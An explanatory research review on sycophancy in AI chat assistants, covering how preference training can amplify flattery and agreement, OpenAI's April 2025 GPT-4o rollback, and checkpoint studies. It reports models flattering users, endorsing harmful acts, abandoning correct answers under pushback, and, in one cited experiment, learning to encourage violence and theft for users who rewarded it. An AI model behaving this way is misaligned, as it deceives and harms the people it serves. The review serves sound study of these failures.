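# Helpfulness training, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests under flattery

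## What the question asks and what would answer it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on large language models, which are programs that generate text. They train these assistants to be helpful, which in practice means doing what a user asks in a way that people rate highly, and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. Assistants have a well-documented tendency, called sycophancy, to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement. A separate question, which is harder to test, is whether training for helpfulness also makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request after the user has praised it or built on its earlier answers.

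Suppose a tenant wants the landlord to repair the heating and asks an assistant to write a letter. The assistant writes one. The tenant replies that it is the clearest letter they have ever read and asks for a firmer version that mentions the cold nights, and the assistant writes that too. Then the tenant thanks the assistant for understanding so well and asks for a doctor's note, with a doctor's name at the foot, stating that the cold flat has caused a chest infection. No doctor has seen the tenant, so the assistant should decline.

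If the assistant writes the note anyway, it might have done so for anyone who asked. The praise might also have led it to comply, or the two letters already in the conversation might have, since a third letter is a small step from a second. Any of these explanations could be true whether or not the developers had ever rewarded the assistant for pleasing people.

### How a model comes to answer, and to refuse

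According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Given the tenant's first message, a base model might answer it or keep writing as the tenant, because both are plausible continuations.

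*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) outlines the two stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with the answers they want. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model more likely to give the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically does this with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer and whose scores guide the training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Helpfulness training is any SFT or preference optimisation that rewards doing what the user asks and pleasing the user.

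Models learn to refuse largely in the same training stages, though base models also refuse some harmful requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) describes refusal as withholding assistance that advances harmful goals, and notes that any finite set of training examples leaves other requests unseen. For example, a developer can train a model on a thousand requests for forged documents without including one that follows a friendly conversation about heating.

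Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells programmers to send the full conversation history with each API request, because by default the service keeps nothing from one request to the next. Software joins the messages into a single sequence, with markers showing who wrote what, and the model continues it. So when the tenant asks for the doctor's note, the praise and both earlier letters are part of the same input as the request. Anthropic's instructions also allow programmers to write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Experimenters can therefore keep the final request fixed, word for word, and change only what comes before it, such as whether there is praise or whether the model wrote the letters.

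### Praise, endorsement and help

Four things in such a conversation are easy to confuse: the model praising the user, the user praising the model, the model endorsing harmful conduct, and the model helping with it.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful measurement of models praising users. It defines praise as any positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products, which excludes sympathy such as "I understand why you feel that way". Praise is sycophantic when it exceeds what the situation warrants. For example, solving 5 + 5 may warrant warm congratulation for a child but not for a mathematics professor. The score is the amount of praise in a response minus the warranted amount, with negative results set to zero. The warranted amount depends on how good the user's contribution was and how able the user is.

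Across 13,200 test cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 12.0% of its responses, GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rates varied even more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% of those on chemistry. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's statement raised Qwen's rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. These rates depend on what counts as excessive praise, which is contestable. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses by hand, and two experienced schoolteachers who judged responses without the researchers' guidelines agreed with them only moderately. The direction of the differences therefore looks more reliable than the exact percentages. The study did not measure refusal.

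Flattery here means praise or appreciation that the user gives the model. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition from communication research, in which flattery is overt, excessive and often strategic praise meant to secure some benefit. The motive doesn't matter for a model, since sincere and calculated thanks can be worded identically. Du and colleagues also hold that sycophancy between people and AI systems goes almost entirely from system to user, and suggest that users rarely flatter a model because it brings them no reward. That is a reasonable guess about most users, but if praise does weaken refusal, users who want something the model ought to withhold would have a reason to flatter it.

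In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how often 11 models affirm what users have done or mean to do, including harmful acts. They gave the models three kinds of text: 3,027 requests for personal advice; 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which the forum had judged to be the poster's fault; and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on one's own work. Another language model judged whether each response affirmed the user's action. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the quarrels and endorsed the potentially harmful actions in 47% of cases.

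The Decoder describes one of the quarrels, in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person had done nothing wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

The 47% figure covers only responses that explicitly affirmed or explicitly declined to affirm the action. The median model gave 1,432 such responses to the set's 6,560 statements, so the figure does not mean that models approved of nearly half the harmful actions put to them. The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are also old. For the present question, the larger problem is that the judge counted either encouraging or assisting the user as affirmation, so a warm sentence and a worked-out plan scored the same. The users in these texts were also mostly describing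 what they had done or might do, not asking the model to produce anything.

Harmful compliance is narrower and means giving usable help with a request that the model should refuse. If the assistant tells the tenant that a forged doctor's note would certainly get the landlord's attention, it has endorsed the forgery but has not yet complied. Writing the note is harmful compliance, even if the assistant expresses no approval or gives a warning first. Agreeing to write the note but providing nothing usable is not harmful compliance.

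Part of the confusion comes from the word sycophancy itself, which researchers apply to a wide range of behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors and only 12 with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed a good deal over which behaviours qualify. The disagreement shows up in test results. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that checks whether models abandon answers when a user objects, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks for excessive validation in personal advice. Ye and colleagues sort the literature into eight categories, none of which is granting a harmful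 request.

There is some evidence that these behaviours differ inside the model, not only in name. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used simple claims such as "18 − 12 = 5" to distinguish agreeing with a false statement from calling the user brilliant. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance could not explain the agreement. Agreement with falsehoods and praise for the user corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in the numerical activity that produces the model's text. Strengthening one direction changed the matching behaviour and barely affected the other. If two behaviours that are both called sycophancy can change separately, there is little reason to assume that compliance with harmful requests changes with either.

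A stricter definition supports the same conclusion. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a response sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference, a view of themselves), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift weakens what they call epistemic integrity (grounding in fact, scrutiny of premises, willingness to correct). Warmth or agreement alone does not qualify. By this test, a model could give accurate instructions for something dangerous without being sycophantic, because its mistake was deciding to help and it was truthful throughout.

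### Four links

The suspicion that helpfulness training makes models give way to flattery joins together four claims:

- Helpfulness training makes a model more sycophantic.
- Praise from the user makes a model more likely to grant a harmful request.
- A model's own earlier answers make it more likely to grant a harmful request that builds on them.
- Helpfulness training is the reason why praise and earlier answers have these effects.

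Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A model might learn in training to tell people their poems are wonderful and still refuse to forge a doctor's note, however nicely they ask. Or praise might make it more likely to comply for reasons unrelated to a wish for approval.

Pre-training could supply such reasons. A base model continues text in the manner of the text it has seen. In most written exchanges, someone who has helped twice helps a third time, and thanks are more often followed by further help than by a quarrel. A model could learn both patterns before any reward training. The commitment effect is the rise in compliance after a model has granted a smaller, similar request. On this account, it would occur because the model keeps each part of a text consistent with what came before. Sycophancy may also begin in pre-training, since Yang and colleagues found that base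 models score above zero on all three of the benchmarks they used.

Helpfulness training could also reduce compliance with harmful requests, the opposite of what people fear, because developers often teach refusal in the same stages, sometimes in the same batch of data. A model that has been through the whole process may be both more eager to please and much harder to misuse. Only a comparison designed to separate the effects of helpfulness training from those of refusal training would show which is responsible for each change.

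### The comparison that would settle it

That comparison needs four measurements. Researchers would give the same harmful requests to a model with helpfulness training and to the same model without it, making each request once plainly and once after praise. The numbers below are invented.

| | Plain request | After praise | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without helpfulness training | 10% comply | 14% comply | 4 points |
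| With helpfulness training | 12% comply | 30% comply | 18 points |

The interaction effect is how much more flattery raises compliance in the trained model than in the untrained one:

(trained, flattered − trained, plain) − (untrained, flattered − untrained, plain)

With the invented numbers this is (30 − 12) − (14 − 10) = 14 percentage points. Training alone adds 2 points to the starting rate of 10%, and praise alone adds 4, so if the two effects simply added up, the trained and flattered model would comply 16% of the time. It actually complies 30% of the time, and the extra 14 points are the training's effect on the model's response to praise. The same calculation works for the commitment effect, with an earlier granted request in place of the praise.

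The usual benchmarks for sycophancy measure agreement and validation but not refusal, so a sycophancy score cannot provide any of these four numbers. It is also an unsafe proxy for them. In the largest of the three models that Wang and colleagues trained on flattering answers, an intervention cut sycophancy by 62.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while refusal of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a request as harmful and answer anyway to please the user, but they treat this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

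The compliance rate of a finished model after praise is also not enough to answer the question. Suppose an assistant grants 30% of harmful requests after praise. Without knowing its rate without praise, we can't tell whether praise had any effect. If that rate is 12%, praise raised compliance by 18 points, but training may not have increased the effect of praise. If praise also raised the untrained model's compliance by 18 points, from 22% to 40%, the interaction effect would be zero, and training would have made the model safer in both conditions.

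Even with all four rates, the answer can depend on the scale. Suppose, again with invented figures, that praise raises an untrained model's compliance rate from 40% to 50% and a trained model's from 2% to 8%. In percentage points, the interaction effect is minus 4, so training seems to have made the model less responsive to flattery. But praise multiplies the trained model's odds of complying by about 4.3, compared with 1.5 for the untrained model. Percentage points are the better measure of how many extra harmful answers praise produces. Odds are probably better for judging whether training has created a sensitivity to praise, since a model that refuses nearly everything has little room to move in percentage points. Readers can calculate both measures if a study reports all four rates.

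The estimate is also noisy because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 200 separate requests in each cell of the table above, the 14-point estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. Giving both models the same requests in both conditions usually reduces the noise, but a test on a few dozen prompts could easily miss an effect of this size or show one that isn't there.

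The test also needs an untrained model for comparison. A base model is a poor choice because it differs from the finished assistant in nearly everything, including whether it treats a request as something to answer. A cleaner test would start from one model and train two copies on data that differ only in how much they reward pleasing the user, with the same refusal examples in both. The plain and flattered requests would also have to differ only in praise. This is difficult because users who flatter a model to get something usually press for it as well. Wang and colleagues kept their harmful requests fixed but added a suffix urging the model to comply, and such a demand could weaken refusal even without praise.

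## How rewarding approval can make a model sycophantic

Training can make a model more sycophantic without anyone intending it. If people tend to prefer answers that please them, preference optimisation makes those answers more likely. The size of the increase depends on how strong the preference is and how strongly the training optimises for it.

### From comparisons to a changed model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual RLHF procedure. A model that has been through supervised fine-tuning writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit the reward model, which gives every answer a number. A common way to connect the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

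chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, people are equally likely to pick either one. If answer A's reward is 0.5 higher, they pick A about 62% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change them.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage. The training raises the average reward of the policy's answers but subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards answers that the reward model judges badly, or settle on a few high-scoring ones. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty follows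 a simple rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / beta)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller beta weakens the penalty and shifts probability further towards high-reward answers. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Suppose the tenant had drafted the letter to the landlord and asked the assistant for its opinion. Before preference optimisation, 20% of the model's answers flatter the tenant, so the odds of flattery are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raters only slightly favour flattery, choosing it over a plain answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to 0.5 more reward for flattering answers. If beta is 0.25, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, so about 65% of answers now flatter the tenant.

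The table repeats the calculation for other rewards, with the same starting share and the same beta.

| Extra reward for flattery | Raters choose the flattering answer | Odds multiplied by | Share that flatters after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.14 | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 7.4 | 65% |

Training increases flattery only if flattering answers earn more reward. If they earn the same reward as other answers, their share stays at 20% however strong the training is. The rule also only reweights answers that the starting model might already give, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Some of the tendency to flatter therefore has to come from earlier training.

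### What people and reward models prefer

The best-known early test of whether real raters reward agreement is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had found that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all adjusted their answers to the user's views, and they looked for the cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as often as a much larger reward model trained on the same data.

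Changing one feature of an answer while holding the others equal changed the chance that people preferred it by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. A 6-point effect is small in any one comparison, but it corresponds to the 56% row of the table, where the share of flattering answers doubles.

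Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, which were the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, although they weren't the people who held the mistaken belief.

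Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. In one test, Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest reward. This made the model less likely to give in to a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor feedback to what the user liked. Some sycophancy was already there when reinforcement learning began, and the reward model didn't remove it.

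More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement in the human data. It separated agreement with valid claims, which is often correct, from agreement with claims that needed correction. An AI grader scored how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

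| Dataset | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. People most clearly rewarded the wrong kind of agreement in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions and there was a large gap in favor of agreement with invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims, so people don't always prefer agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that data full of valid claims could teach a model a general link between agreement and reward.

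Preference data also favor some forms of agreement over others. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Reward models can favor sycophantic answers even when they have the relevant knowledge. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. They kept only questions on which a model gave the correct answer the highest reward, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored answers that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove this bias by deleting one direction from the models' internal activity, but they could not reduce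 agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other trade-offs.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when a biased reward produces a more sycophantic model. Their main theorem covers any trait of an answer, and says that optimisation increases the trait when, among the starting model's answers, the trait goes together with a high value of exp(reward / beta). (They write exp(beta × reward), so their beta is the inverse of the one used here.) For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its share is:

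p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of answers with the trait, M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(reward / beta) over answers with and without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In the tenant's case, counting the reward for a plain answer as zero, the share of flattering answers rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.28, or about 0.45, from 20% to 65% as before.

The theorem requires only that flattery correlate with reward. If flattering answers also happen to be clearer or more detailed, and raters reward clarity, training will increase flattery even if nobody likes it for its own sake. The effect also depends on the factor p × (1 − p), which is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with a given false belief, so training has little to amplify.

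When optimisation is fairly weak, training favours the group of answers with the higher average reward, so a measured bias in average reward is a good guide to the direction of change. Under stronger optimisation, it is a less reliable guide because rare answers with very high rewards can reverse that direction. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while one correction in a hundred gets 10 and the rest get 0. Agreement has the higher average, so weak optimisation increases it. But with beta at 1, M₁ is about 2.7 and M₀ is about 221, so training moves the model towards correction.

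Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the only comparisons that can create it. They define the raters' bias as the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer in those pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, this bias equals the gap in average reward. The bias can be zero or negative even if raters favor the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few pairs where they overwhelmingly reject it can outweigh many where they narrowly prefer it.

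These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training only approximates all three. One of the theorems still holds if the reward model fits imperfectly, as long as the raters' bias is large compared with the error in that fit.

To see how often the conditions hold, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with a user's mistaken view or challenge added. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and correcting answers scored higher on the rest. They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where reward favoured agreement and fell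 on the others, as the theory predicts. The size of the reward gap is less certain, because the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, and the reward models may have scored the more encouraging style higher.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such agreement is beta × log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative. Applied to flattery in the tenant's case, the penalty would be 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which cancels the extra reward and keeps the share of flattering answers at 20%. Of all the policies that avoid an increase, the one this penalty produces is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. But the penalty does not reduce the original 20%. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against a flawed detector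 could learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their correction, so its practical drawbacks are unknown.

They also suggest that feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight could avoid inheriting human biases, but this depends on the rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model against scoring guides that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the guides that emphasised the values than with those that suppressed them. Values chosen at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

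### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat application collect this kind of judgement, and OpenAI has described what happened after it gave this feedback a larger role.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

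A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the reward. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

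The formula shows how this could happen even if no single signal is absurd. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 0.2 off the reward for flattery. With beta at 0.25, training would cut the 20% share in the tenant example to about 10%. If user feedback then adds 0.7, the net reward is 0.5 and the share rises to 65% instead. OpenAI has not published the real weights or a test of each change on its own, so its explanation is plausible but not proved.

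Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction. That reaction was poor evidence, because users who enjoy agreement would approve of a sycophantic model both in training and in the trial.

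By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Why a reward for agreement need not reward harm

None of this shows that a model trained to please will help with harmful requests. OpenAI did not report in either account that the updated GPT-4o refused fewer of them. The formula applies separately to each request, so forging a doctor's note can earn a very different reward from praising a letter. Raters may dislike the forgery, and developers can penalise it directly. Sharma and colleagues note that Claude 2's training used human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

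Suppose a model starts by granting 20% of requests for forged notes, and granting one lowers the reward by 1 point. With beta at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of granting a request by exp(−4) and cuts the share granted to about 0.5%. The same training run could therefore raise flattery from 20% to 65% and nearly eliminate the forgeries. Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict in training, so the outcome depends on how the rewards for each are balanced.

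Flattery from the user would matter if it changed that balance. If the compliments led the reward model to score a forged note more leniently, training would teach the policy to comply after the tenant's praise. If the reward model penalised the forgery just as heavily with or without the compliments, the reward wouldn't train the policy to treat the two cases differently. Knowing that a reward model generally scores agreement highly isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

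The safeguard also fails if the people giving the reward want the harmful help. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a Llama 3 model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model that they badly wanted to do something harmful and rated it well for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging violence, theft and drug use, and sometimes advising users on how to do it. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with the rest.

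Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The models that became harmful often scored no worse on sycophancy tests than they had before training. Another language model played the users, and real people may seldom give such ratings, so the experiment shows what this kind of reward can teach a model but not how often it does so. The simulated users pressed for support instead of praising the assistant, so the experiment did not test the effect of flattery.

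## At which training stage sycophancy appears

If rewards for approval are the main source of sycophancy, a model should be much less sycophantic just before preference optimisation than just after it. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial assistants, because the companies release only the finished model. A few developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved after each training stage. In 2026 several research groups tested these checkpoints for sycophancy. Some attributed it to pre-training, some to SFT and some to preference optimisation, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

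### Three open models, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues tested three small open models: SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI. They ran the same three benchmarks on every checkpoint.

In SycEval, the model answers 1,000 factual questions in mathematics and medicine, and another model writes rebuttals to its correct answers, ranging from plain disagreement to an invented journal citation. The score is the share of these rebuttals that make the model change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the opinion benchmark, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022, users introduce themselves, state a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and ask the model which side it takes. A model that ignored the user's view would side with the user about 50% of the time. The ELEPHANT score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings,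 avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's assumptions.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yielding to rebuttals (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
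| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's opinion score, during a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which mainly rewards answers that a program can check.

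The changes between the base model and SFT are larger. Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points, while yielding to rebuttals fell by 8 to 18. These figures are averages, and individual behaviors changed by different amounts. When people asked OLMo 3 for advice, the base model validated their feelings in 47% of its coherent answers and the SFT model in 84%, compared with 19% for human advisers. But the base model already accepted 86% of users' questionable assumptions, and SFT raised that only to 89%. SFT seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, while its tendency to accept users' assumptions was mostly there before.

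The fall in yielding to rebuttals comes entirely from mathematics, where the rate dropped by 27 to 30 points in all three models. On medical questions, it rose by about 20 points in SmolLM3 and 18 in Tülu 3, and barely changed in OLMo 3. The mathematics rate may have dropped because SFT made the models better at arithmetic, so they held their correct answers more firmly. If so, the lower score is weak evidence that they had become less willing to please.

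Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. SFT and preference examples activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data. This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results, because the top datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were mathematics word problems about invented people, and it is hard to see how these would teach flattery. In the preference data, the chosen answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three model families, which is what one would expect if preferences reward agreement.

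### Firmness, push and flip

A model may keep its answer because it gives little weight to the user's suggestion or because it was very confident to begin with, and even a carefully measured rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish the two. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They use multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly, then add a sentence suggesting a particular wrong option. Because the answer is a single letter, they can read each option's probability directly from the model.

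Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one before the suggestion appears:

firmness = log(probability of own answer) − log(probability of suggested answer)

The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A flip happens when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the firmness. Push and firmness are measured in natural logarithms, so a push of 1 multiplies the odds of the suggested answer against the model's own by about 2.7.

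Suppose a user is asking which organ makes insulin and thinks it is the liver. In this invented example, a base model gives the pancreas a probability of 60% and the liver 20%, while the finished model gives the pancreas 97% and the liver 1%.

| | Firmness | Push | Lead that remains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.9 | Flips to the liver |
| Finished model | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | Keeps the pancreas |

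The user's suggestion shifted the finished model more than the earlier version, even though the finished model's lower flip rate makes it look less sycophantic. It kept the right answer only because that answer started with a larger lead. A wrong answer with the same lead would be just as hard to change.

Real models show much the same pattern. In Yao and colleagues' tests, post-training (everything after pre-training) multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy on most question sets changed by only a few points. Finished models therefore flipped less often than their base models when a question came with a suggestion, even though the suggestion pushed them no less.

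De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar result with 56 open models. They compared base models with finished ones on identical questions and found that the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. Almost all of the improvement came from larger leads. Finished models were not detectably harder to push relative to the spread of each model's own leads. Above 7 billion parameters, finished models were usually more robust than their base versions, but some smaller ones were much less robust.

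As a control, De Marez and colleagues told the model who the user was, such as a child or a professor, or offered it a reward, without suggesting any answer. Each cue flipped fewer than 1% of answers. They did not test praise, but the result suggests that a social cue may have little effect on a factual answer unless it comes with something for the model to agree with.

### Deference and capitulation

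Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each a base model and the models trained from it: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They found two kinds of sycophancy that seem to begin at different stages of training.

The first is deference to a claim in the prompt. The researchers placed a sentence naming one of the answer options before each question, and varied who was speaking, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. Every base model moved towards the named option, and moved further for some sources, such as a professor, than for others, such as a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each lineage on each of four question sets, and the direction of the difference was the same in the finished model as in its base model in 196 of 200 cases. Because the order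 was already present in the base models, Yao and colleagues trace this deference to pre-training.

Part of this effect comes from mentioning an option at all, though, rather than from deference. A sentence that only noted that option B was on the list had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that B was correct. In base models, the professor's word or the user's own opinion added only about 1 to the effect of a mention alone. Post-training raised this to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 models. So pre-training produced a weak tendency to weigh sources, and some developers' post-training made it much stronger.

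The second behaviour is capitulation, in which a model drops its answer after the user says it doesn't seem right and asks if the model is sure, without giving a reason or another answer. The researchers sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer. Base models dropped at most 20% of their correct answers in almost every fifth and almost none in the firmest. The exception was the Qwen2.5 base model, which dropped more of the answers it held loosely. Finished models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every lineage with a usable base model capitulated more after post-training.

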